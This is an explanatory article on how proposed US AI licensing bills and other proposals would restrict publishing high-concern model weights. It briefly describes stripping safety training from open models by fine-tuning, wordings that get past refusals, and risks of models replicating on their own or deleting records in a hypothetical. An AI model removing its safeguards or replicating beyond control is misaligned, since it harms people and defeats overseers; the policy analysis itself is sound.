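# Restrictions on publishing model weights in high-concern tiers of proposed AI licensing regimes

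## What it means to publish model weights, and how tiered licensing works

Tiered licensing is a proposed way of regulating artificial intelligence. The law would sort AI models into classes of concern, impose no requirements on developers in the lowest class, and require a government permit for work on models in the higher ones. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download, as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have done, would have particular difficulty complying, because they give up most of their control over a published model and many licensing duties depend on that control. Some proposals would therefore forbid publishing the most capable models, and others would allow it only with permission. Opponents argue that regulators should instead judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do without it.

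### Weights, and what a downloaded copy allows

A computer runs a large AI model by turning the user's text into numbers, multiplying and adding those numbers through many layers, and turning the result back into text. The model's weights are the numbers the computer multiplies by. During training, a program works through a huge collection of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to produce better outputs, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program to carry out the arithmetic and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

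An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. This is a looser standard than "open source", because the developer may keep the training data and code private or attach conditions to the license. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

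Some open-weight models run on a personal device, while others need specialized hardware. *Beyond the binary* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), examined the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public library for such files, and found that some were about 400 times the size of others. A rule that treated "open-weight models" as a single category would ignore these differences.

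Someone with a downloaded copy of the weights can run the model in private. The developer does not see the questions or answers, and may not know the copy exists. This is a large advantage for anyone with confidential data, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) counted it among the benefits of open weights in a 2024 review.

The same person can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it can add abilities that the developer left out. In the *Public Safety* section of its review, NTIA cited Evo, a model for biological design. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, somebody fine-tuned Evo on data about a class of viruses that infect humans less than a month after its release.

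Retraining can also remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but this training is much easier to undo than to add. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while preserving its performance. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered not to refuse requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CFG cited research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

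Finally, anyone who has a copy of the weights can pass it on, altered or not. In January 2026, Vicens reported for Reuters in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the security controls of the big AI platforms, and that someone had removed the guardrails on hundreds of them.

### Access through a service, and why publication is different

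Most people instead use the leading American models through a web page, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software query the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, so customers receive the model's answers but not its weights.

This leaves the developer with a good deal of control. The developer can screen requests and answers, keep records, and close the account of a customer who seems to be preparing an attack. It can also correct a flaw for every user at once by changing the model on its servers, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

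Safeguards on hosted models can fail. Users find wordings that get past a model's refusals, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which gives them another way around its safeguards. NTIA acknowledged both problems but said that the operator of a service has countermeasures, such as filtering the data that customers send and mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning, which do not work reliably once people hold the weights themselves. Misuse of a downloaded model is also hard to notice unless the person responsible uploads the altered version. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, similarly found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

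At least one major publisher of open weights, DeepSeek, makes the same distinction in its own rules. Under a risk policy posted on December 3, 2026, it assesses its web and API service separately from the release of weights. Liu Xiaojie, a journalist at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) that DeepSeek does this because the guardrails on its servers are not released with the weights. DeepSeek therefore committed to testing, without those guardrails, every model it plans to publish. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

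The central fact in the dispute is that the release of weights, in NTIA's words, "cannot feasibly be reversed". A developer can delete the file from its own site and ask others to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise dated the loss of control from the moment of publication. On a smaller scale, DeepSeek removed its policy document from its website within a day, but readers had already saved it, and the news site Guancha used their copies to write *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

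A company that underestimates a model's danger can correct the mistake if it offers the model as a service, but not if it has published the weights. The mistake then also includes whatever other people later learn to do with the model. A regulator can order a company to shut down a service a year after launch and expect the order to have some effect. For published weights, that order would come too late, so a rule against publishing dangerous models has to apply before publication, when there is the least evidence about the model.

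Permanence also benefits users, because a laboratory or business that builds on a downloaded model need not worry that the supplier will change it, raise the price or cut off access. Guancha reported that DeepSeek defended open weights partly because local copies make users less dependent on a single provider. Outside researchers can also examine a published model directly, and NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing. A rule against publication removes these benefits along with the risk, which is why its supporters usually confine it to the most capable models.

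### How a tiered regime works

Licensing proposals usually use tiers to limit their scope. A test assigns each model to a tier, and the tier determines what the developer must do.

Many proposals assign models to tiers, at least at first, by the computing power used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations called FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, which suits a rule that has to apply early, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The alternative is to test capabilities directly, for instance by measuring how well a model helps with a cyberattack. This is a closer measure of the danger, but a developer must train the model, or a good part of it, before anyone knows which tier it belongs in.

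The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, combined the two kinds of test in an early scheme. The developer of a system that only plays chess would have no duties. The developer of a model with early signs of dangerous capabilities would register with a national authority, and authorities would audit the model for safety wherever people could use it. A stricter level would cover models that reach 10²⁶ FLOP or could cause major harm.

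A tier can also depend on what other models can do. DeepSeek sets tiers this way in its own company policy, which has no legal force. In each area of risk, it compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier, meaning the most capable models anywhere. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open-weight one after routine tests. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight one needs further analysis and, as Liu reported, approval from an internal ethics committee. If the new model reaches the frontier, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis shows an adequate margin of safety.

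The heaviest duty in a licensing regime is to obtain a permit, which is a regulator's approval that a developer needs before doing specified things, such as training or releasing a model. This is a much stronger requirement than disclosure, which is what the FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, would ask of developers. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), developers of frontier models would have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would license the organizations that verify developers' work, rather than the developers themselves.

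### The Center for AI Policy and its four tiers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) went further than most by twice drafting a permit regime as a complete bill. CAIP was a small nonpartisan organization in Washington whose mission, according to its executive director, Green-Lowe, was "to directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation". It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member counted more than 400 meetings with congressional staff over two years, and admitted that nobody really knows how much they achieved.

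In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced its first bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA). The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to run the permit system. It also covers AI hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers, according to CAIP's *Release* (2024). The Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA) followed a year later.

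Neither bill is law. CAIP wrote them as templates, and in *Model Legislation* (2024) it said it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the text. In *Model Legislation* (2025) it acknowledged that the second bill was relatively ambitious given the mood in Congress that year, but thought it close to the minimum that would protect humanity. CAIP also offered to help any office that wanted to use a small piece of the bill without CAIP's name on it.

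The 2024 bill has four tiers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and quoted the definitions that the table below condenses.

| Tier | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern (Tier 1) | No capability likely to pose major security risks; initially, any model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern (Tier 2) | A small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks; initially, 10²⁴ FLOP or more | Register the training plan in advance and test the model every month |
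| High concern (Tier 3) | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months of passage | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

A model can change tier while its developer is still training it. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model begins in Tier 2, so the company registers who is doing the training, where, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Every month it tests the model on a set of benchmarks. If the model scores 80% on any of the benchmarks that mark high concern, the company must report the result and stop training, because the model is now in Tier 3 and the company needs permits.

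A model can also enter Tier 3 by being about as good as the best in existence, even if no one has found a dangerous capability in it. The drafters included such models because they believed these models pose threats that people do not yet fully understand. It is less clear whether an open-weight model that trails the frontier by four to seven months counts as "very near" it. If it does, Tier 3 covers the leading open-weight models on this ground alone; if not, regulators would have to show a capability that could pose major security risks to place them there.

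A panel of three randomly chosen officials would have 60 days to decide on each application. They could refuse, ask for changes or attach conditions, and an applicant who lost could appeal within the agency and then go to court. Narrow tools such as weather forecasting and fraud detection would qualify for a short form. The panel would score all other applications against criteria that include the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz supported much of the bill, but he thought this part gave officials too much room to favor some companies over others and would have preferred more fixed requirements.

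### Three ways to restrict publication

A proposal can restrict the publication of weights by banning it, requiring a permit, or imposing duties that a developer can hardly meet once the weights are public.

The simplest restriction is a ban. The law sets a threshold, by computing power or capability, and forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model above it. It is less clear how a government would carry out such a ban, and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether it could be done at all.

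Under a permit rule, publishing weights is lawful once a regulator has approved it, so the rule's effect depends largely on the approval criteria and who applies them. American law complicates this because weights might count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considered that question unsettled and wanted any licensing regime for weights to include free-speech protections either way.

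A law can effectively ban publishing weights without mentioning publication. For example, it might require every developer of a high-concern model to monitor the model's use and shut it down if necessary. A company that runs the model as a service can comply at some expense, but a company that has put the weights on the internet cannot, because it has no control over the copies other people run.

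In practice, a bill may use more than one of these. CAIP's 2024 bill requires a permit for deployment, and the permit criteria include plans for monitoring and shutdown. The bill also instructs officials to consider the benefits of openness and forbids them to automatically reject models with published weights. Mowshowitz still did not see how a high-concern model with published weights could qualify, and concluded that it would have to be illegal under any serious reading of the criteria.

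## The weights permit in the Center for AI Policy's model bills

RAAIA, the 2024 bill, does not explicitly ban publishing high-concern weights. Mowshowitz's conclusion that publishing them would have to be illegal depends on how officials would score an application, so it can be tested by following one through the permit system.

### Four permits for one model

As Mowshowitz read the bill, each of the four permits for a high-concern system is narrow. A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and a company that substantially adds to it must apply again. A training permit covers one system with the features the company declared in advance. A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and the company must apply again if either changes substantially. The weights permit covers possession of one specific set of weights.

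For a company that offers its model as a service, the weights permit is mostly a security rule, because only a few organizations need permission to hold the weights. If the weights are published, many more people hold them, and everyone who downloads a Tier 3 model appears to need a permit to keep it. Fine-tuning the model produces different weights, and the bill requires a new permit for each substantial change to a model. Mowshowitz understood why the drafters wanted this, but he wondered whether the agency would approve trivial changes quickly and focus on those that carry real risk.

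The deployment permit raises a similar problem. Anyone who downloads a published model can use it, so the developer cannot list the users in advance or notice when the group changes. Mowshowitz thought the rule about users would make sense if applicants could choose between a broad permit and a narrow one with looser standards, such as a permit for research only. A developer that publishes weights would always need the broad permit.

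The bill would waive the application fee for open-source applicants, researchers, and those who qualify for the short form. The draft does not specify any fee amounts. Mowshowitz remarked that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous, and if the fee is small, the exemption is worth little.

The short form itself, which is less than two pages long, might help some open developers more. Qualifying tools include search engines, recommendation engines and image generators, and developers have published the weights of many image generators. Mowshowitz was uneasy about that part of the list, and argued that access to the short form should depend more on a system's capabilities and less on its developer's stated purpose. His argument is stronger for published weights, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it for a purpose not stated on the form.

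### An application to publish a high-concern model

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model with the required hardware and training permits, and the model scored above 80% on a hacking benchmark, which put it in Tier 3. The company now wants to post the weights on a public website. It needs both a weights permit and a deployment permit, and the panel will score each application against a separate list of criteria.

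The weights criteria, in section 8(h), cover whether the applicant knows its customers' real identities, how it prevents theft of the weights, whether it allows access only to people with the proper permits, and how dangerous the weights are.

To identify users, the company could make people register under a verified name before downloading. But once someone reposted the file elsewhere, the company would no longer know who had it, and a download restricted to approved people is not really publication. Mowshowitz was unsure whom the drafters meant by "customers". He hoped they meant organizations with a deployment permit, which would spare a developer from identifying every end user. Even on that reading, the company would not know which organizations had obtained the weights.

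This criterion led to a public argument. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, complained that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking false, citing the fee exemption and a requirement that regulators apply safety rules fairly, so as not to disadvantage open approaches. Neither has much to do with identity checks. On Mowshowitz's reading, the panel scores projects on whether they know their customers, so Chilson went too far in describing this as an absolute duty. But a project that cannot do it would still lose marks, and Green-Lowe did not address this in his letter.

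The theft criterion is awkward to apply to published weights. A company can guard the weights well until release, and afterwards nobody needs to steal them, so an applicant could argue that the criterion no longer applies. A panel would more likely reason that preventing theft is meant to keep the weights away from people without permission, and that publication gives those people the weights.

The criterion favors companies that give the weights only to permit holders. A company applying to publish its weights could not satisfy it, however much it improved its plan, because publication gives the weights to everyone.

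The danger of the weights is the only criterion in 8(h) that depends on the model. Mowshowitz inferred from it that the drafters saw degrees of danger within the high-concern tier, and he wanted them spelled out. The company's model would do badly on this criterion because of its hacking score, but a model in Tier 3 only because it was close to the frontier might do well.

The deployment criteria are in section 8(j). Mowshowitz's summary has seven entries, one of which combines two considerations that the bill lists separately. The table also separates them.

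| What the panel would score | Can public weights satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the model is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, under plausible conditions | No. Users can remove the alignment by fine-tuning |
| A plan for tracing the system | No. The developer does not know who runs the copies |
| A plan for preventing use, access and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety laws | No. Someone can copy the file from one country to another |
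| A plan for preventing later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from making the system riskier | No. Anyone with the weights can change them |
| A plan for monitoring the system and shutting it down if needed | No. The developer cannot reach other people's machines |
| The danger that the model could advance AI capabilities | Depends on the model |
| The danger that the model could survive, replicate or spread on its own | Depends on the model, though publication spreads copies in any case |
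| Direct catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons and hacking | Depends on the model |

Mowshowitz found that an application to publish any model's weights fails on five of the eight considerations. He did not count the weights criteria, which weaken the application further.

Some of the five failures are more certain than others. The answer on alignment could change if researchers find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The criterion about foreign users would also be a problem for a hosted service, and Mowshowitz objected to it for all developers because he thought a company with adequate precautions should be able to serve people anywhere. He also found the criterion about later changes puzzling, since fine-tuning a high-concern model would need its own permit anyway. An open developer might argue that this permit requirement is its plan for later changes, because people who want to modify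 the model will have to apply first. That plan would depend on a great many anonymous people obeying the law. Even if the agency dropped both criteria as poorly drafted, the company would still have no way to trace its model or shut it down.

The panel would also consider general factors, including the company's plans for insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents. The agency could require outside audits and penetration tests (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), which a company could complete before publishing. Insurance would be harder to get, because an insurer would have to price the risk from unknown users' actions over an unlimited period and could not ask the developer to withdraw the product.

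### What the open-source clause leaves to the regulator

Section 8(k) directs officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source systems. One risk is that such a system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later turns out to be dangerous. The benefits include what society gains from voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. Because the clause forbids automatic determinations, the panel must score the application against all the criteria before it decides.

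Mowshowitz did not think this made any difference. He read much of the rest of the clause as describing systems that would be open in name only. He thought a developer might be allowed to share a high-concern model's source code or training data, depending on the details, but not its weights. He argued that any sensible list of criteria, not just the drafters', would give the same result once a legislature had decided that these models are highly dangerous, because most safety requirements assume that somebody remains in control of the model. He thought that people who see little catastrophic risk in future AI should oppose every version of the bill, and that the argument about open weights is really about that risk.

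He was right about the criteria, but the bill sets no pass mark and does not fix how much each criterion counts, so the number of failures does not decide an application. The agency would write the scoring rules and update them at least once a year, and it could leave out a listed requirement if it explained why. For example, it could decide that a developer need not be able to shut down a model whose dangers are slight. A panel could then grant a weights permit for a model that was in Tier 3 only because it was near the frontier, if testers had looked hard for dangerous capabilities and found none. The company with the hacking model would have a much weaker case, because it also does badly on the criteria that depend on the model.

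A conditional approval is less helpful to an open developer than it sounds, because the obvious conditions, such as releasing the weights only to vetted laboratories, would rule out publishing them.

The appeal board could consider a refused application afresh. The ban on automatic determinations might matter on appeal, since a panel that refused a permit only because the weights would be public would have violated it. Mowshowitz thought the appeals favored the wrong side, arguing that they give companies several attempts even though the worst mistake in this field is to release a dangerous model.

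Other provisions favor caution, making it harder for the agency to approve open models than to refuse them. By September 1 each year, the agency's head would review whether the thresholds for high concern are adequate. Mowshowitz noted that the review would not cover whether they are still necessary, and wanted it to. If the agency made a definition or a scoring criterion stricter, a court could overturn the change only on clear and convincing evidence that overturning it would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, welcomed a provision that gives a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who is not cautious enough.

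The considerations in 8(k) do not include any comparison with what people can already download. The list is not closed, so a panel could make that comparison, but it is not required to. If two companies applied to publish equally dangerous models, one the first of its kind and the other no better than several models already on the internet, both would do equally badly on the five criteria about control.

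CAIP posted the bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), on March 11, 2024. On March 29, it answered a request for comments from NTIA, which was preparing its review of open weights. CAIP's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that the government prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It also recommended better methods for monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable systems might arrive.

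That second recommendation omits the balancing in 8(k) and supports Mowshowitz's view of where the bill would lead. It is consistent with Green-Lowe's assurance about fair treatment if he meant mainly the great majority of open projects, which fall below the high-concern tier. NTIA did not take the advice on weights. It proposed that the government collect evidence on the risks and benefits of open models, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks became significant enough.

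On balance, RAAIA creates a strong presumption against publishing high-concern weights, though a regulator could set it aside for a model that looked fairly harmless. This is somewhat weaker than the ban Mowshowitz described, but the difference would probably be small for a model that is in Tier 3 because of a dangerous capability.

### Models that are already public

The bill exempts existing systems, for reasons that date back to the organization's public launch on August 28, 2023. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced the launch and described an attempt to give the US government a "stop button for AI". Thomas Larsen was then the executive director, and Green-Lowe, who later succeeded him, was the legislative director.

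The organization's proposal at that time would have required a license for any "frontier" model, with no tiers. One test for "frontier" status was a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Developers who worked with open models objected in the comments on Larsen's forum post announcing the Center for AI Policy launch. One searched Hugging Face for models based on Meta's Llama 2, found 3,276, and concluded that each would need government review. Another pointed out that a test based on the amount of training data would cover almost every language model from the previous six months.

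Larsen dropped the data test and promised to exempt existing open models. Giving his personal opinions, he agreed that putting those models "back in the box" was intractable. He thought it dangerous to publish the weights of models at the frontier of the day, and he wanted to stop the open frontier from advancing. He also said the organization planned to move to a tiered system in which developers in the lower tiers would report their work but not need a license, which is roughly what RAAIA became.

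Larsen justified the 70% line by comparing new models with what was already available, which is the same reasoning that opponents of licensing use. Llama 2 was then the best open model and scored 68.9%. Larsen saw little point in regulating anything weaker, since a person who wanted such a model could use Llama 2. So he set the line just above Llama 2's score and expected to raise it as better open models came out.

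Larsen disagreed with his critics about models above the threshold. He granted that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he thought people could plausibly build something dangerous on top of a model better than Llama 2. He also worried that if governments ever agreed to halt AI development, anyone who wanted to continue in secret could start from the best open model. He therefore wanted the government to be able to stop the best open model from improving.

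The exchange also exposed a difficulty with exempting existing models. Commenters on the Center for AI Policy announcement noted that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%, although the original did not. People would keep making such versions after the law took effect. If regulators treated each one as a new system, the exemption would cover the original model but not the work people do with it. If they exempted every descendant of an exempt model, developers could keep improving the old models without a permit, which Larsen hoped to prevent.

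### Penalties and the power to seize weights

RAAIA backs its permits with criminal penalties. The felonies Mowshowitz listed carry 10 to 25 years in prison and include training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly violating a permit's conditions, knowingly making false statements in an application, and ignoring an emergency order. The rule about conditions would cover a developer that posted its weights online when its permit required it to restrict access.

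Lesser offenses carry sentences of six months to a year, plus fines. One such offense is using or improving a frontier model without a permit, which could cover people who download a model as well as the company that published it. Mowshowitz thought use alone deserved leniency, but he found it odd that a developer who never applied for a permit would face a lighter penalty than one who applied, was denied and went ahead anyway. Prosecutors would have trouble finding most downloaders. In the 2023 discussion, a critic of the Center for AI Policy said a license for fine-tuning Llama 2 would be impossible to enforce and warned that unenforced laws damage the credibility of whoever passes them.

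The bill would also let the president declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk related to AI, with any extension requiring Congress. During an emergency, according to Mowshowitz, the government could suspend permits, require safety precautions, limit access to hardware, impose a general moratorium and seize model weights. Chilson wrote in Reason that officials could also destroy hardware and software and remove people from buildings, and that the head of the agency could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without the president. Green-Lowe replied that the agency's emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

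Seizure would work best against a company that keeps its weights private, because officials would know where the copies are and could take them or lock the company out. If the company had already published the weights, everyone who had downloaded them would still have the model after officials took the company's copy. The criminal penalty for ignoring an emergency order seems to allow for this, since it applies to people who fail to take the steps within their power. The agency would therefore have another reason to be strict about permits, since it could not rely on the emergency powers to correct a mistaken approval.

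### The tier above high concern

RAAIA leaves the definition of its highest tier to the agency, but section 9 lists what the deployment rules for that tier should take into account. Officials would consider whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there is a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned, and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate on its own, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

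These standards concern the system itself, while most of the Tier 3 criteria concern how well the developer controls it. A model that met them might be safe to publish, since nobody would need to monitor it. But the word "inherently" sets a very high bar. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons would not be enough, and for a published model the inability would have to persist through any further training by others.

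Mowshowitz expected no system in this tier to pass, with a small reservation about future methods of mathematical proof. He read section 9 as a formal way of telling companies that, for now, they may not deploy such systems in any form, including as a service. If he is right, this tier needs no separate rule on publishing weights. Until the agency had written its deployment requirements, the most dangerous models would presumably go through the Tier 3 process, which uses scoring and leaves room for discretion.

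### What the 2025 bill changed

The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced RAIA on April 29, 2025. Green-Lowe's *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* described it as a more "Republican-friendly" version that relies more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would hire independent auditors to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards or refuse the deployment permit.

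The announcement mentions neither open weights nor a separate permit for holding weights. Kraus also omits both from a short description of the bill in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the newsletter in which CAIP announced its closure. CAIP evidently no longer presented weights as a main feature of its plan. The deployment permit would then be the most likely obstacle to publishing weights, provided that posting them online counts as deployment. If the law did not specify this, a developer could claim that it had only shared a file, not deployed a model.

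If publication counts, the auditors would make many of the judgments that RAAIA left to a panel of officials. They would have to decide whether a model has sufficient safeguards when anyone can remove some of them. They would learn little about the weights alone by auditing the model as the company runs it, with filters on its servers. Green-Lowe complained that outside evaluators usually get a preview or prototype that lacks the full capabilities of the finished product, and he hoped that a legal requirement would give them the leverage to insist on more. Testing the finished product is especially important for open weights, because the developer cannot fix the published version after the auditors discover that they tested a different one.

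The largest change for open developers is that RAIA requires no permit from developers of narrow systems or from any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Under RAAIA, a model could enter the high-concern tier because of its abilities, however little it cost. A company that built an equally capable model for $900 million could publish the weights without a permit under RAIA.

The spending test also goes back to the discussion in 2023. One commenter on the Center for AI Policy announcement suggested dropping most of the other tests and licensing only models that cost more than $10 million to train. Another replied that this was the wrong measure, because better hardware and algorithms lower the cost of training every year. The same objection applies to RAIA's floor, which is a hundred times higher. If the figure stayed fixed while costs fell, developers could publish increasingly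 capable models without a permit.

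## Bans, release approval and emergency orders in other proposals

RAAIA leaves the decision about publishing weights to officials who score an application, and RAIA leaves it to auditors and a federal office. Other proposals range from a ban to a power the government could use only in an emergency. They also differ in how early the government would learn of a planned release.

### Bans

Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department had hired to study the dangers of advanced AI, published its Action Plan in March 2024. The plan urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. It also called for a new federal agency that would set a limit on computing power above which training would be illegal, and a lower limit above which developers would need the agency's permission to train or deploy models.

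A ban is easier to follow than RAAIA's permit system, because a developer knows from the start that it cannot publish the weights and has no panel to persuade. But a ban's success depends on where lawmakers draw the line. If they base it on computing power alone, officials cannot use test results to correct a poorly drawn line, as they could under RAAIA.

A ban on publication also does little about copies that people already have. Depending on its wording, it might make reposting the weights illegal, but anyone who downloaded them before the law took effect could keep using them.

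The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, would intervene earlier, at training. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft international agreement under which countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where RAAIA's Tier 2 begins, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers in those countries would therefore have no new models above 10²⁴ FLOP to publish.

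The agreement would affect existing copies by restricting hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI data centers, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Most public models could still run within this limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, at 80 gigabytes each, and a very large model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight is stored as a single byte.

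That person could also fine-tune it to remove its safety training, which takes only a tiny fraction of 10²³ FLOP. Larsen feared that people would build a far stronger model on top of a public one. MIRI's limits would make that much harder, but they would leave today's public models roughly as useful and as dangerous as they are now.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set the evaluations and could block dangerous models. Independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess developers' work,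 would play a large part in the evaluations.

The natural reading is that posting weights online counts as releasing a model, since no other kind of release gives outsiders more access. On that reading, a developer would need approval to publish weights, and the effect on open developers would depend on the standard for approval, as it does under RAAIA.

The effect of release approval would also depend on whether one approval covers every form of release. A company might win approval for a model that runs on its own servers, with filters on requests and answers, and later decide to publish the weights. If the original approval still applied, the company could publish a model that reviewers had judged safe only behind those filters. If reviewers instead had to assume that any model's weights might be published, they would be too strict with companies that never intend to publish. RAAIA avoids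 both problems by requiring a separate permit for weights.

Requiring approval before release has no effect on models that are already public. The regulator's power to block a dangerous model might extend to them, but using it would not remove the copies other people already have.

### The practice the bill would formalize

Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, described how this worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned to give everyone access.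 On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

OpenAI cooperated with a government request that no licensing law required it to follow. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for frontier models. According to ML Strategies, a government relations firm, the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or distributing AI models. Other developers may find it hard to refuse a government that can make trouble for them in other ways, but such pressure is not a permit requirement. The pressure may be increasing. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

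A limited preview suits a hosted model well because the company can widen access gradually or close it again. A company that plans to publish weights can also start with a preview, by first offering the model as a service or lending the weights to laboratories that promise to keep them secure, but it cannot go back to a preview after publication.

The current practice also depends on developers telling the government their plans in advance. OpenAI did, but if a company posted its weights without warning, officials would have no chance to make a request. The MONITOR Act would close this gap for any developer within reach of American law by making it a violation to publish without approval.

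### Federal safety standards: the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three main bills before Congress, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

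This arrangement helps in judging open weights because an evaluator who works inside the company and tests the model before staff use it is better placed than an outside auditor to examine the weights without the company's filters.

Supporters of open models could object, with partial justification, that the bill would require permission to publish. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the secretary has to step in to stop a release, whereas under the MONITOR Act a developer cannot release anything without approval. If evaluators found no problem and the secretary did nothing, a developer covered by SAFE AI could presumably go ahead. But the model would still have to meet the federal standards, which could be as restrictive as a permit requirement. For example, a standard that required safeguards to survive fine-tuning would exclude almost every open-weight model today, without any official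 refusing an application.

Another objection is that developers would be responsible for versions of their models that other people have fine-tuned. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The scope of this liability depends on what counts as unintended and on whether a fine-tuned version is still the original developer's model.

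If a criminal downloads a model, retrains it to break into computers and uses it to rob a bank, the model is doing what the criminal intended. A rule about unintended actions fits that case badly, and a court would more naturally hold the criminal responsible. The developer has more to fear from accidents. A business might fine-tune the model to manage its orders and accidentally weaken its safeguards, as CFG found can happen, and the model might then delete a supplier's records without anyone intending it. The supplier could sue the business, but might also argue that the original developer should pay because it made the model.

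The objection is therefore stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Congress could answer it by treating anyone who substantially changes a model as its developer for liability purposes. Without such a rule, a company that published weights would face a risk it could not measure, because it would not know who had changed the model or what they were using it for.

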